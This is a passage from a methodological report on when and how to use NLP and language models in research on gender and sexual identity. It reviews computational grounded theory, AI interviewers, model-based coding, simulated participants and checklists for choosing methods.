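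The third step is to check such patterns across all the texts. Software found 2,775 mentions of individuals and 1,799 of organisations in the New York texts, compared with 3,421 and 5,567 in the Chicago texts. Nelson also used a dictionary of words that people had rated for concreteness, and found the New York texts 6% more abstract. For comparison, the gap between a work by Kant on ethics and the Wikipedia page on Germany was 16%.

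She concludes that the two cities had different political traditions, which lasted through the gap between the two periods. However, she checked the patterns on the same texts that had suggested them, so her results show that the patterns run through those texts, but not that other groups in the two cities wrote the same way. She also studied only one organisation per city in each period, which makes it hard to separate a city's tradition from an organisation's habits. Interviews alone could not have covered the earlier period, whose members had died, and members from the later one might not have known how abstractly they wrote.

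### Measuring and interpreting

Nelson describes her method as a way to "measure meaning". In *Interpretivism and AI* (Sociologica, 2026), Friese objects that grounded theory, as she learned it, did not aim to do this. Strauss used coding to interpret what people do. Researchers who measure try to remove their own bias so that others will get the same result, whereas interpretive researchers in Friese's tradition rely on reflexivity.

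Some gay people say "my partner" to avoid coming out, and some straight people say it in support, so that the word no longer reveals that a speaker is gay. Software counts both as the same gender-neutral word. To tell these uses apart, a researcher has to know who is talking to whom, and why.

Friese has used counting to decide which academic texts to read closely, and thinks that research on social media probably requires it. But she objects to people presenting measurement as interpretation, which she thinks they do partly because qualitative researchers have made "positivist" an insult. She contrasts Nelson's method with one by the sociologist Noortje Marres, whose team mapped a few YouTube videos of self-driving cars by hand, analysed many more with software, and considered how YouTube had shaped the results. A researcher studying "partner" could similarly ask how Reddit's division into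 communities affects what people say in each.

Friese is right about the difference, but her objection affects Nelson's description of the method more than Nelson's findings. The New York texts name more individuals than organisations, whether or not the analysis is called interpretation. *Computational Grounded Theory Revisited* (2022) makes a criticism that could affect the findings. It argues that the method wrongly assumes that software finds natural clusters of meaning, that a researcher can understand texts after limited reading, and that indirect checks are enough. It proposes that computers assist the analysis instead of leading it.

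The choice of how many groups to use is also a problem for Bamman and colleagues, who chose 20. Researchers can test this choice by changing the number and checking which results still appear, and Nelson reports that topics such as abortion and the Vietnam War appeared in all four of her models. Limited reading is harder to make up for, because a researcher who has read only ten documents on a topic may take literally a sentence that every member of the organisation would have recognised as a joke.

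## Can language models do the interviewing, the analysis or the answering?

A language model can read every document on a topic, even when the researcher has little time. It can also interview people, or make up answers for people nobody has interviewed. A model may be good at one of these jobs and bad at another. For example, it might ask Andrea sensible questions but be bad at imitating Andrea's answers.

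### Interviews by chatbot

An AI interviewer is a chatbot that follows an interview guide and writes its own follow-up questions. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to be interviewed by such a chatbot or by one of two people with some training in interviewing. All the students typed their answers in the same chat window and knew whether a person or a machine was interviewing them. The questions were about a time they had got help with their studies and a time they had needed help but hadn't asked for it.

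The chatbot took about 3 seconds to write a question, while the human interviewers took about 39. In roughly half an hour, it asked an average of 31 questions, compared with their 14, and collected 65% more text. Individual answers to the chatbot were shorter, though that difference may be due to chance. Two coders also rated a sample of answers for specificity, meaning how much concrete detail each answer gave about particular experiences. Answers to the human interviewers scored slightly higher, but with so few students the true difference could be anything from nothing to about 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

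Guven and colleagues describe this as the first direct comparison of its kind, but Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2025) had already published a smaller one in *AI Conversational Interviewing*. In that study, students in a survey methods class either interviewed each other about politics or answered questions from GPT-4.

| Study | Interviewer | Interviews | Average answer | Specificity (1 to 5) |
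|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guven and colleagues | Chatbot | 20 | 112 characters | 3.6 |
| Guven and colleagues | People | 21 | 150 characters | 3.8 |
| Wuttke and colleagues | Chatbot | 5 | 52 words | 3.1 |
| Wuttke and colleagues | People | 6 | 33 words | 3.6 |

The two studies differ on which interviewer gets longer answers, possibly because the chatbots behaved differently. The newer study's chatbot often kept asking questions until it reached the researchers' limit of 44, which leaves little time for each answer. In the older study, GPT-4 often failed to follow up on surprising or unclear answers, although it had done so in earlier tests. Wuttke and colleagues suspect that small changes to its instructions were responsible. So the figures depend on how the researchers set up each chatbot as well as on what the model can do.

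Neither study compared a chatbot with an expert interviewer. Guven and colleagues say that experts remain the right choice when a project can afford them, and that their own design probably put the human interviewers at a disadvantage. Typing removed tone of voice, and the interview guide left out the friendly introduction that usually helps build trust. But both chatbots ran on models far weaker than current ones, and Guven and colleagues chose a small model that they could run on their own computers.

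The small model also malfunctioned. On the first day it repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long passages unrelated to the conversation. The researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. These malfunctions did little harm in a study about asking for help with coursework, but they could have distressed someone who had just described an assault.

### Length, detail and depth

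Guven and colleagues used the amount of text as a rough measure of depth, and acknowledge that this is contestable because a brief phrase can carry a lot of meaning. For example, Andrea's remark that silence is "restful" would score badly on both length and specificity, yet it reveals a reason that a researcher might never have thought of. A minute-by-minute account of one phone call with a client would score well on both and might reveal nothing new. The coders also rated each answer with only its question for context, although "restful" means little to anyone who hasn't read what came before it.

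In *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026), an AI conducted 252 interviews in which some participants spoke their answers, some typed them, and some could choose. Spoken answers contained 236% more words than typed ones but only 28% more thematic codes, so each thousand words contained about 60% fewer codes. The extra ideas may still be worth having, especially if software does the transcribing. But 65% more text in another study could easily mean far less than 65% more insight.

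A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,800 Americans in July 2024 about the most important national issue, the economy, where they got their news and what work they did. For one group, a chatbot followed up each open answer with at most one request for more detail. This made answers about politics and the economy more specific and produced more explanation, but it didn't make them more complete or relevant. The new words were also no more distinctive than those other respondents used. The first follow-up made people 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to quit.

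Asking a follow-up question is a small part of what an interviewer does. If Andrea says "it's restful", a chatbot can easily ask for more detail. A good interviewer might instead remember that Andrea mentioned renewals ten minutes earlier and ask whether silence would still be restful if no money depended on it. To test whether current models do this, researchers would have to read whole interviews. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) observes that most research on AI interviewing has evaluated the results, such as how informative the answers are, which reveals little about how the conversation went.

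### What people will tell a machine

Sarah O'Connor's November 2026 column for the Financial Times, also published as *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (The Irish Times, 2026), discussed how answers depend on who is asking. One of her examples, which Guillaud (2026) summarises in *Qui pose la question ?*, is a long-running British survey about work. In 2024, 14% of people interviewed face to face said they were dissatisfied with their job, compared with 23% in a parallel online survey. Francis Green, who worked on the study, thinks people sometimes gave a rosier account when another person was in front of them.

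*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), which evaluates AI voice interviewers, cites years of research suggesting that people may be more open about sensitive topics in automated surveys than with human interviewers. That would matter a great deal in research on stigma, because Andrea may also play down a problem to avoid seeming ungrateful. But the online survey had no AI interviewer, and the people who answer online may differ from those who let an interviewer in. A chatbot that talks like a person might also bring back some of the wish to make a good impression. The paper also cites a study in which more conversational chatbots got people to reveal more about themselves but slightly increased their tendency to give socially acceptable answers.

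Other researchers have asked people how they feel about AI interviewers, which is easier than finding out what they would reveal. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents to follow-up surveys said they were at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a person about money, crime and violence. In *Testing AI-powered interviewers with vulnerable groups*, the British innovation foundation Nesta describes trying a prototype with five parents of young children. The prototype started with simple questions, such as the children's ages, and moved on to stress and difficult births. The parents generally saw it as a safe space without judgement. However, Nesta asked only how they would feel about such questions, without asking them to share their own experiences, and it had recruited them from contacts who were keen to help.

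O'Connor reports mixed results from Nesta's wider use of AI interviews. In early trials, the interviews produced short, superficial answers, and some participants used ChatGPT to look for the "right" ones. More recently, people who were sceptical of AI still gave short answers, but others found it easier to share their experiences when they didn't have to look another person in the eye. People who could use their first language gave much richer answers than in face-to-face interviews. This could help a researcher who speaks only English and wants to hear from nonbinary migrants, though an interpreter might help too.

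None of the comparisons by Guven, Wuttke or Barari and their colleagues was about identity. Guven and colleagues' study of students who needed help came closest to a sensitive subject, since some people find needing help embarrassing to admit. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the chatbot used a button to skip questions, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 students interviewed by a human used it. Guven and colleagues can't tell whether refusing a machine felt less rude, whether the students took the interview less seriously, or whether they were tired of follow-up questions. If refusing felt less rude, the skips are partly good news, because people should be free to keep things to themselves. But a researcher who studies silence would want to know why the students skipped questions, which the chatbot interviews didn't reveal.

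Andrea might also worry about who will read the transcript. Guven and colleagues kept their transcripts on computers they controlled, partly because sending personal stories to an AI company raises problems with confidentiality and European data protection law. This is a strong reason to accept a weaker model when a leaked transcript could out someone. Valli found that 55% of participants preferred typing to speaking, for comfort and privacy. Someone who isn't out at work can type an answer on a lunch break without colleagues overhearing.

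A Social Science Space critique of Anthropic's AI interviewer objects that an AI has no positionality, meaning no social position or life history that shapes how it understands a participant. It cannot be the nonbinary interviewer Andrea might speak to more frankly. But a model has tendencies that affect an interview. If it tends to blame prejudice without evidence, as several models did in Goel and colleagues' test, it might keep asking Andrea about discrimination and overlook the burst pipe. A researcher could check for this before the study by giving the chatbot identical answers with different stated identities and comparing the questions it asks.

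A person can also conduct the interview while a model suggests questions. *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026) tested this with 17 interviewers. GPT-4o wrote follow-up questions during the conversation, and a second interviewer could edit them and chose which to pass on. The interviewers still worried about harmful or discriminatory wording and about who would be responsible for any harm. They also thought participants might feel less respected if the interviewer was paying attention to a screen.

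### Can a model code what people say?

Anthropic has used its model Claude to interview more than 80,000 people in 159 countries about their use of AI. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about seven years of full-time work to read them all. O'Connor fears that researchers will therefore let AI do the reading too, and end up with a smooth summary of conversations they neither held nor read. Whether that would be a loss depends partly on how well a model codes the transcripts.

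Barari and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot could code answers. It assigned each answer from another group of respondents to a category, such as "inflation", and asked the respondent to confirm it. Three human coders later coded 100 answers to each question using the same list of categories. Where the chatbot had suggested a category, it matched the choice of most of the human coders for 71% to 91% of answers, depending on the question.

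| Question | Respondents confirmed the category | Human coders agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is doing well or badly | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Barari and colleagues think many respondents simply said yes, though respondents know better than coders what they meant and could in principle be right. Fewer than 5% of respondents chose "none of the above", whereas the coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers. If a chatbot asked Andrea, "So you're afraid of discrimination?", Andrea might agree just to get to the next question, and the data would record a fear that Andrea doesn't have, apparently in Andrea's own words. Barari and colleagues suggest showing people several categories instead of asking for a yes or no.

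In *Dynamic Surveys*, Lei, Ladenburg and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o to group open answers into themes while a survey is running. Their software then asks respondents to rate and rank the themes and comment on how their own views compare. They tried it with 93 students, on career advice and gaps in the curriculum. They recommend it for early exploration, when there isn't time for deep interpretation, and cite earlier work suggesting that analysis by models alone may be less diverse.

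Barari and colleagues regard their survey chatbot's results as a minimum, because it ran on a model from the GPT-3 family and had no examples to learn from. They cite more recent evaluations in which language models classified 91% to 94% of open survey answers correctly. Current models may well do better. But an answer like "inflation" is much easier to code than an hour-long interview in which Andrea weighs up whether to correct a client.

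High overall agreement can also hide a complete failure on a rare theme. Suppose people describe silence as restful in 40 of 1,000 passages. A model that always misses this theme but codes everything else correctly agrees with the human coder on 96% of the passages. A researcher should check agreement for each code separately and read some of the passages that the model left uncoded.

Some labeling errors particularly affect statements about identity. Hoy, Bilal and Liou (2023), in *Grounded Models*, had two models label hundreds of patients' online posts as positive, negative or neutral. BERT, the older model, too often labeled a post negative when the writer disclosed their condition. A model with the same fault might label "I'm nonbinary" as negative. GPT-3.5 instead missed some descriptions of painful symptoms. Hoy and colleagues, who work at a consultancy that employs both ethnographers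 and data scientists, found these patterns by reading the errors. They improved the results by defining each label and adding worked examples to the instructions. Both models are now old, but the approach also suits newer ones, since it requires only someone who understands the posts.

### The open letter and its critics

Some qualitative researchers reject generative AI regardless of its accuracy. In *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research*, an open letter on behalf of 419 researchers from 32 countries, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) call generative AI "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis". The group includes Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis, a widely used way of finding themes in which the researcher's own position is part of the interpretation.

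Glessmer (2026) lists the letter's three reasons: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research needs to be done by humans, and the technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter out toxic content. The signatories accept that the last reason is more ethical than methodological but regard all three as connected.

In a Times Higher Education reply, *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, James Goh (2026) argues that qualitative researchers won respect by insisting on slow, painstaking reading, which became part of who they are, and that AI now threatens it. He cites a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions in which an AI agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time. In one disagreement, the AI counted a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument. The analysts had dismissed the anecdote, but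 on reflection decided they had been wrong. Goh concludes that an AI can make researchers more reflexive without being reflexive itself.

Goh is chief executive of AILYZE, which sells AI software for qualitative research. His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, and the letter's argument could likewise be sound even if he is right about the signatories' motives. His 96% figure doesn't refute that argument. Matching an expert's interpretation doesn't show that a reflexive analysis is good, because two good researchers may interpret the same interview differently. The anecdote is better evidence for him, because the researchers still did the interpreting and the AI only gave them a reason to look again.

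The letter is most persuasive about a researcher who asks a model for themes and publishes them. She can't examine how her own position shaped an interpretation that she didn't make. The letter is less persuasive about a researcher who has read every transcript, developed her themes and then asks a model to find passages that contradict them. She can ignore what it finds, and she would have missed anything it misses anyway. The signatories could fairly reply that the model's suggestions would influence what she notices, but colleagues' suggestions do this too, and many researchers welcome them.

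Several other replies accept part of the letter's case. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh shares the letter's concerns about meaning, bias and the environment but doesn't think they justify a complete ban. Greenhalgh proposes asking who has authority over the interpretation, and separates analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. Susanne Friese, Nguyen-Trung and Powell (2026) also defend AI as support for a researcher who stays in close control. It is more useful to ask who controls the analysis than whether AI was used, though a tired researcher with 300 transcripts may start out in control and gradually stop checking.

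Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, object that generative AI is not one method, and point out that researchers can configure many open models themselves. They argue that these models suit qualitative work better than older software because the models take context into account. (Nelson also developed computational grounded theory.) A small model running on a university's own computer also avoids some of the harms in the letter's third reason, though somebody still had to train it. The discussion has spread to management research, where Murray (2026) wrote an Organization Science editorial on it, *Qualitative Research in the Age of AI*.

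### Simulated participants

A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer as if it were a member of some group. A researcher could simulate Andrea by telling a model that it is a nonbinary person from Turin who works for an insurance company in Munich, then asking why it never corrects clients. The researcher could collect 1,000 answers in an afternoon without recruiting anybody.

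*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes some of the research that made this idea popular. Argyle and colleagues gave a model the social backgrounds of real survey respondents, and the spread of its answers resembled the spread of opinion in the corresponding groups. Park and colleagues simulated about a thousand real people, basing each simulation on a two-hour interview with that person. The simulations matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone gave the same answer to 80% of the questions the second time, a typical simulation would match 68% of that person's answers.

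That is probably the best evidence for simulation, though each copy required two hours of a real person's time. Such copies might replace a second round of questions, but this evidence doesn't show that researchers can skip the first round.

Simulated people can also be useful without standing in for any group. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) discuss an experiment in which people led teams of AI agents. How well people led the agents correlated strongly (0.81) with how much they improved human teams. The agents served as a test of leadership, which the researchers could check against real teams. Identity is a harder case, and *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) notes that most simulation research has been about surveys or has neglected the effects of identity.

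The main study of identity is *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson. They compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and found that the models misportrayed groups, giving answers that didn't represent what their members say, and flattened them, making their members seem too alike.

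Both problems plausibly stem from how models learn. Online text seldom states who wrote it, so a model may learn to imitate blind people from sighted people's stories about them. Models also tend to produce likely answers, so common opinions can displace unusual ones. To measure flattening, the researchers used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers and calculated how far apart the lists were. They also counted how many different phrases and multiple-choice answers the models gave.

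Flattening is especially damaging when researchers want to discover unexpected reasons. Suppose one in ten nonbinary employees finds silence restful, but only one in a hundred simulated employees mentions it. Thirty interviews with randomly chosen nonbinary employees who speak openly would have a 96% chance of revealing this reason, while thirty simulated interviews would have a 26% chance. Another 3,000 simulated interviews would almost certainly produce it, along with reasons that no real person has, and the researcher couldn't tell which were which without asking people.

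Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also object that identity prompts essentialise people by treating a group label as though it determined what they think. Andrea's reasons for staying silent included a burst pipe and pay that depends on renewals, and neither follows from being nonbinary. As remedies, the researchers tested replacing the label with a name that suggests an identity and increasing the randomness of the output. A name is an unreliable signal of identity, as Andrea's shows. Randomness makes answers more varied, but the variation may not match how people differ.

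### Do newer models simulate people better?

The four models in that study are out of date, but newer research has found similar problems. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight models on simulated people with 26 characteristics each. The models kept the most stereotypical characteristics and dropped the rest. In both cases the researchers examined, further training intended to improve the impersonations made this worse. A longer description of Andrea might therefore still produce a generic nonbinary person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) likewise argues that richer descriptions do not make models faithful to individuals.

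*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) gathers results from several other teams. One team compared simulated copies of particular people with the people themselves on 164 outcomes. The copies varied less than the people on 154 of them, and the copies' answers correlated with the people's at only about 0.2. Another team combined 20 data sets from more than 130 countries into a test on which the best model scored about 41 out of 100. Letting models do more computation before answering didn't help, so this weakness may not disappear as fast as models' weaknesses in mathematics have.

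A correlation of 0.2 seems hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' 85%, perhaps partly because the two figures measure different things. If 80% of employees say they feel comfortable at work, a model that gives this answer for everybody matches 80% of them but can't identify anyone who is uncomfortable. The studies also gave their models different information about people, and a two-hour interview may be better material than a questionnaire.

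Simulated data can also produce false findings. In one set of comparisons, between 68% and 83% of the effects that were absent in people became statistically significant in simulated data. At that rate, if a researcher simulated tests of ten changes to a personnel form that make no difference to real employees, seven or eight might appear to work. A simulation that reproduces a known result may just be repeating what the model saw in training. Of 53 simulation studies in one review, only one took steps to rule this out.

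### Objections that accuracy would not answer

Other objections would remain even if simulations were accurate. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), Agnew and colleagues reviewed proposals to replace research participants with AI, often with the promise of lower costs and more diverse data. They argued that replacing people conflicts with the reasons for including them, which are representation, inclusion and understanding. Sloane and colleagues warned about exploitative participation, but replacing people with AI would remove their participation altogether. Andrea's employer, for example, could claim to have consulted nonbinary customers about its letters without having spoken to one.

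For *Simulacrum of Stories* (2025), Kapania and colleagues interviewed 19 qualitative researchers and had them try interviewing a language model. At first, many were surprised by how much the model's stories resembled those of their real participants. After a few more questions, they noticed that the answers lacked depth and context. They also objected that the people being simulated cannot consent, refuse or decide how to present themselves, as real participants can.

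These objections are strongest when the researcher reports the simulated answers as findings about a group. *UnexpectedParrots* proposes a more modest use, testing a questionnaire before people see it. The software creates 50 simulated people, asks them a question and shows the researcher how each one interpreted it. If one takes "Are you out at work?" to mean out to colleagues and another to mean out to clients, she can reword the question. She uses only these disagreements and gets the actual answers from real participants. Even if all 50 interpret the question the same way, it may be ambiguous, because simulated people are too alike.

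## How can a researcher decide whether a question needs NLP?

Several researchers have published questions to ask before using technology. Some are for designers deciding whether to build something, and others are for NLP researchers deciding whether to sort people by gender, race or name. Choosing a research method resembles both decisions in some ways.

### Deciding whether to build

Baumer and Silberman (2011) wrote *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* for human–computer interaction designers and took most of their examples from environmental projects. They asked whether "an equally viable low-tech or non-technological approach" could replace the technology. A conference panel had suggested putting temperature sensors in a garden to show the owner where to plant tomatoes. Baumer and Silberman replied that gardeners had made such decisions for hundreds of years, and that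 a beginner could ask a neighbour.

They also ask whether the technology causes "more trouble or harm than the situation it's meant to address". Churchgoers in one study worried that a handheld note-taking device would disturb their inner stillness during services. Finally, they ask whether the technology solves "a computationally tractable transformation of a problem rather than the problem itself". A carbon calculator can compare the emissions of a hybrid car and a petrol car, but it leaves out the disposal of the hybrid's battery and doesn't prompt the user to consider a bicycle.

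Researchers are especially likely to change a question to suit their tools when the question is about identity. Someone who wants to know why people keep quiet about their gender can easily end up studying how often they mention it, because software can count mentions. The "equally viable" criterion is harder to apply, since an approach may be viable for one purpose but not another.

One of Baumer and Silberman's recommendations is "Don't Stop Building", but they wanted researchers to give equal value to an idea for a new design and a finding that computing doesn't suit a situation. In a blog post, *When the Implication Is Not to Design* (2011), Baumer explained that they intended the paper mainly to start a conversation. That may be why it doesn't explain what to do when the answers conflict.

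Selbst and colleagues are more systematic. They turn their five traps into a sequence of checks, beginning with solutionism. A designer should establish that a technical solution:

1. is appropriate to the situation, given its social context and politics;
2. affects that context predictably, so that the original problem stays the same;
3. can handle a full understanding of requirements such as fairness, including disagreement about them;
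4. models the social and technical requirements of the place where people will use it;
5. takes in the data and the people relevant to the question.

The designer may stop at any point, but should publish the answers as limitations of the work if they continue. For a bail risk score, the checks could include a pilot study to see whether judges follow the recommendations, and a formal way for defence lawyers to contest a score. This is a lot to ask of a small team. Selbst and colleagues accept that some researchers can't work with experts on courts, and encourage them to at least state clearly which settings their results apply to.

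### Deciding whether to use the category

Larson (2017) gives four guidelines in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*. Researchers should state their theory of gender when they formulate the question, avoid using gender as a variable unless the question requires it, explain how they assigned people or texts to categories, and respect the difficulties people may have in stating their gender.

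The theory can be as short as a definition, but it has to suit the question. Larson suggests that the everyday belief in two natural genders might work for a study of how people's language relates to their own ideas of gender. A theory of gender as behaviour that responds to social norms would work better for a study of how trans communities resist those norms. A marketer looking for independent, athletic customers might use a personality questionnaire and ignore gender. Such questionnaires go out of date, though. Women's "masculinity" scores on one introduced in 1974 rose steadily over 15 years.

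Larson's rule about necessity is meant to stop researchers from collecting gender just because it is easy, then checking whether women answered differently from men. A reviewer objected that the rule might discourage people from checking software for bias. Larson replied that gender is a necessary category in such checks. That exception is sensible, but it shows a weakness in the rule, because a researcher can make almost any category "necessary" by rewriting her question to include it. The rule works best if she settles her question before she sees the data.

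Larson calls self-identification the "gold standard" for assigning gender but doesn't think it settles everything, since a 76-year-old American woman and a 20-year-old who recently moved from Turkey to Germany may mean different things by "female". For an earlier study, Larson let participants type their gender into a box and received eight different labels, including "Fem" and "Cis Male". Larson grouped them under "Gender F" and "Gender M", unusual names that draw attention to the grouping. Larson admits the result was still a binary, but readers could see how it came about and object to it.

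A study could follow all four guidelines and still use a classifier where ten phone calls would have been enough. Gautam and colleagues address this problem more directly in their guiding questions on the use of names.

| Theme | Guiding questions |
|---|---|
| Names and people | Is the study about names, or about people via their names? Which aspects of names, and which aspects of people? |
| Context | What is the context? Is processing names with NLP necessary to answer the questions? |
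| Harms and power | What kinds of harm apply, and how can the researcher mitigate them? Is she describing or prescribing? How does the work reinforce or redistribute power? |
| Refusal | Is it still worth it? |

They would also accept research showing that a language model associates the name Marius with "he". They consider it "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about gender bias from imaginary people. They reject judging how well NLP represents women by counting authors called Madeleine, unless someone asks those authors their gender.

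Gautam and colleagues argue that if a question is about an NLP system, processing names with that system is certainly necessary. If it is about human identity, or how people perceive identity from names, they write that NLP "may not be the only or best method available" and recommend considering interviews, case studies or Indigenous approaches to research. These two categories don't cover questions about public language, such as how fast a word is spreading, which concern neither a system nor any particular person's identity.

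The two most detailed lists also differ in their order. Selbst and colleagues begin by asking whether technology is appropriate, while Gautam and colleagues finish by asking whether the work is still worth doing. A team that waits until the end to ask has usually spent months on the project, which gives it a strong reason to say yes. But a team can't judge whether NLP suits a question until it has defined the question. It therefore makes sense to define the question first, consider the method soon afterwards, and remain willing to stop later.

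### A combined procedure

The six steps below combine these criteria. The combination and order are new to this report, and nobody has tested them.

| Step | What the researcher decides | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What would count as an answer? | Whether she wants a meaning, a mechanism (how something comes about), a rate or a system's behaviour | Baumer and Silberman; Gautam and colleagues |
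| 2. Whose account settles it? | Whether the evidence lies with the people themselves, those who perceive them, a set of texts or a system's output | Larson; Gautam and colleagues |
| 3. Can she ask them? | Whether they are alive, within reach and safe to approach | Larson; Gautam and colleagues |
| 4. Does the measure fit? | Whether it captures the sense of identity in the question | Larson; Selbst and colleagues |
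| 5. Would a simpler method do? | Whether a form, a word count or a few conversations would answer this question as well | Baumer and Silberman; Larson |
| 6. Who bears the errors? | Whom a wrong or published label could hurt, and whether to go ahead | All four |

The first step, identifying the kind of question, narrows the choice of method the most. Interviews or close reading usually suit a question about meaning, while a question about a rate needs a survey or a count. Interviews can suggest a mechanism, but confirming it may take an experiment. A question about how a system behaves requires running the system.

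Even professional data analysts can skip this step. In *Building theoretical as well as technical capability*, Brooks describes inviting Aaron Reeves, a social policy researcher at Oxford, to give a talk about topic models to an NLP group at the UK's Office for National Statistics. Brooks expected a talk about code, but Reeves began with how people use language. Afterwards, Brooks thought that the group often focused on how to do something and ignored why.

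The last step applies to data as well as software. Gautam and colleagues describe a list, published in 2012, that gives NLP authors binary gender labels. Others still use the list, which misgenders some of those authors and preserves names they have given up. Its makers could have foreseen this by asking what would happen to the labels after their study.

Four questions show where the procedure leads.

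| Question | What would count as an answer | Whose account settles it | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do nonbinary employees decide whether to share their pronouns? | A mechanism, and what sharing means to them | The employees | Interviews |
| Has "partner" displaced "husband" and "wife" in a decade of posts? | A rate in texts | The posts | A word count |
| Does a moderation system flag harmless posts containing "gay"? | A system's behaviour | The system's output, and readers who judge the posts | Software and human judgement |
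| What share of a conference's authors are women? | A rate among people | The authors | A short survey |

### Sharing pronouns at work

Nonbinary employees who aren't out at work may leave no trace of their gender in what they write there. Ash Salokhiddinova, a server in Toronto interviewed for Xtra's *For non-binary service workers, the price of authenticity is minimum wage*, uses binary pronouns at work because coming out to co-workers would feel humiliating. A classifier run on Salokhiddinova's messages to colleagues would probably not detect a nonbinary writer. People can also change pronouns depending on who they are with. *Pronouns as Social Practice* examines why nonbinary people in Switzerland choose particular pronouns in different settings.

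Interviews can produce the right kind of evidence. For *Navigating identity and professional life*, Kayla Nelson, Zayhowski and MacFarlane (2026) interviewed 12 LGBTQ+ genetic counselors, who advise patients about inherited conditions. Six described themselves as nonbinary. One, when applying for jobs, noticed whether people introduced themselves with pronouns and asked whether the employer's system could handle a name other than a legal name. That was easier than asking how accepting the workplace was. Another had changed pronouns but didn't correct colleagues, who had said that corrections could make others uncomfortable.

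A third participant wondered whether showing pronouns on a Zoom call counted as coming out. This remark would help anyone wording a survey question about being out.

Interviews can also show that a research question rests on a false assumption. A researcher who asks how transgender people decide whether to come out at work is assuming that they have a choice. *Transgender and Gender-Diverse Individual's Experiences of Openness and Concealment at Work*, a Swedish study, describes people who transitioned while staying in the same job. Physical changes made their transition visible to colleagues whether they wanted it or not.

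The right group of interviewees depends on the exact question. Ale-Ebrahim, Gohring and colleagues (2023), in *Pronouns in the Workplace*, held 78 interviews with people who had various stakes in the launch of software for sharing pronouns at work. Those people are a good group for studying how to design and introduce such software. A researcher interested in silence would also need to interview people at companies without such software, and people who would never use it.

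A researcher who wants to know whether sharing pronouns harms people's chances of getting a job needs an experiment, because applicants rarely learn why an employer rejected them. In *gender.neutral@work.de*, Dörr, Ball and colleagues (2026) simulated recruitment and varied how the applicant asked to be addressed. In a preliminary experiment with 248 people, participants misgendered applicants who wanted gender-neutral address more often than those who asked for "he" or "she". The team found no other sign of discrimination, but thought their convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit, might explain the lack of evidence.

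### "Partner" in a decade of posts

This question is about words, so the researcher can answer it without knowing anyone's gender or sexuality, but she has to decide what "displaced" means. Suppose she counts how often each word comes directly after "my" and finds these rates per million words.

| | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "My partner" | 20 | 60 |
| "My husband" or "my wife" | 80 | 80 |
| Share that are "my partner" | 20% | 43% |

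The share of "partner" has more than doubled, but "husband" and "wife" are as common as before. Perhaps "partner" has replaced "boyfriend" and "girlfriend" instead, or people have started to write more about their relationships. To claim that "partner" displaced "husband" and "wife", the researcher would need to see those words decline.

A short program can do the counting without machine learning. She should read a couple of hundred examples to see how many are about business or dance partners. She should also repeat the count for accounts that were active throughout the decade, in case the trend comes from new users who are younger and less often married. If too many of the examples are about business, a classifier might help remove them, and she could check its labels by reading more posts.

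The count won't show why people prefer a word, and explaining that preference was also the weaker part of CH-Wang and Jurgens's study. A researcher who wants the reasons is asking a new question and should go back to the first step.

### A moderation system and the word "gay"

To find out how moderation software treats the word "gay", a researcher has to give it posts containing the word and record which ones it flags or removes. But the software can't determine which posts are harmless, so she also needs readers who know how gay people use the word.

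Suppose gay readers judge 400 posts containing "gay" harmless, and the system flags 60 of them. That is 15%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The researcher then needs to compare this rate with the rate for harmless posts on similar subjects that don't contain the word. If the system flags only 5% of those, it wrongly flags posts with the word more often. To test whether the word itself is the cause, she can replace it in the flagged posts and run them again. She should also include some abusive posts, because a system that never flags anything would make no mistakes on harmless ones.

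If she collects the posts from the site that uses the system, the system may already have removed the ones she is looking for, which would make the error rate look lower than it is. She could ask the company for the removed posts or use posts from another site, although people there may write differently.

She needs NLP here because it is what she is testing. The rest of the work is reading and arithmetic. If the company refuses access, she can interview people whose posts disappeared. The interviews could show that the problem exists and how it harms them, but not how often it happens.

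### Women among a conference's authors

Conference organisers could ask authors about their gender in an optional question on the paper submission form, with a box for people to answer in their own words. They should explain who will see the answers and keep them away from reviewers.

*Nonbinary Systems* (2020) describes a 2019 survey in which planetary scientists could choose "woman", "man", or "nonbinary or another identity", or describe themselves. About 1.1% chose the nonbinary option. The 2011 version had no question about nonbinary identities, so its results couldn't show how many respondents were nonbinary.

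People who take a survey may still skip some questions. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) reports that only 39 of 796 people who completed a survey of the AI community declined to name their employer. Respondents, especially Black respondents, were less willing to state their sexual orientation. An organiser who asks about several kinds of identity should therefore report the missing answers separately for each.

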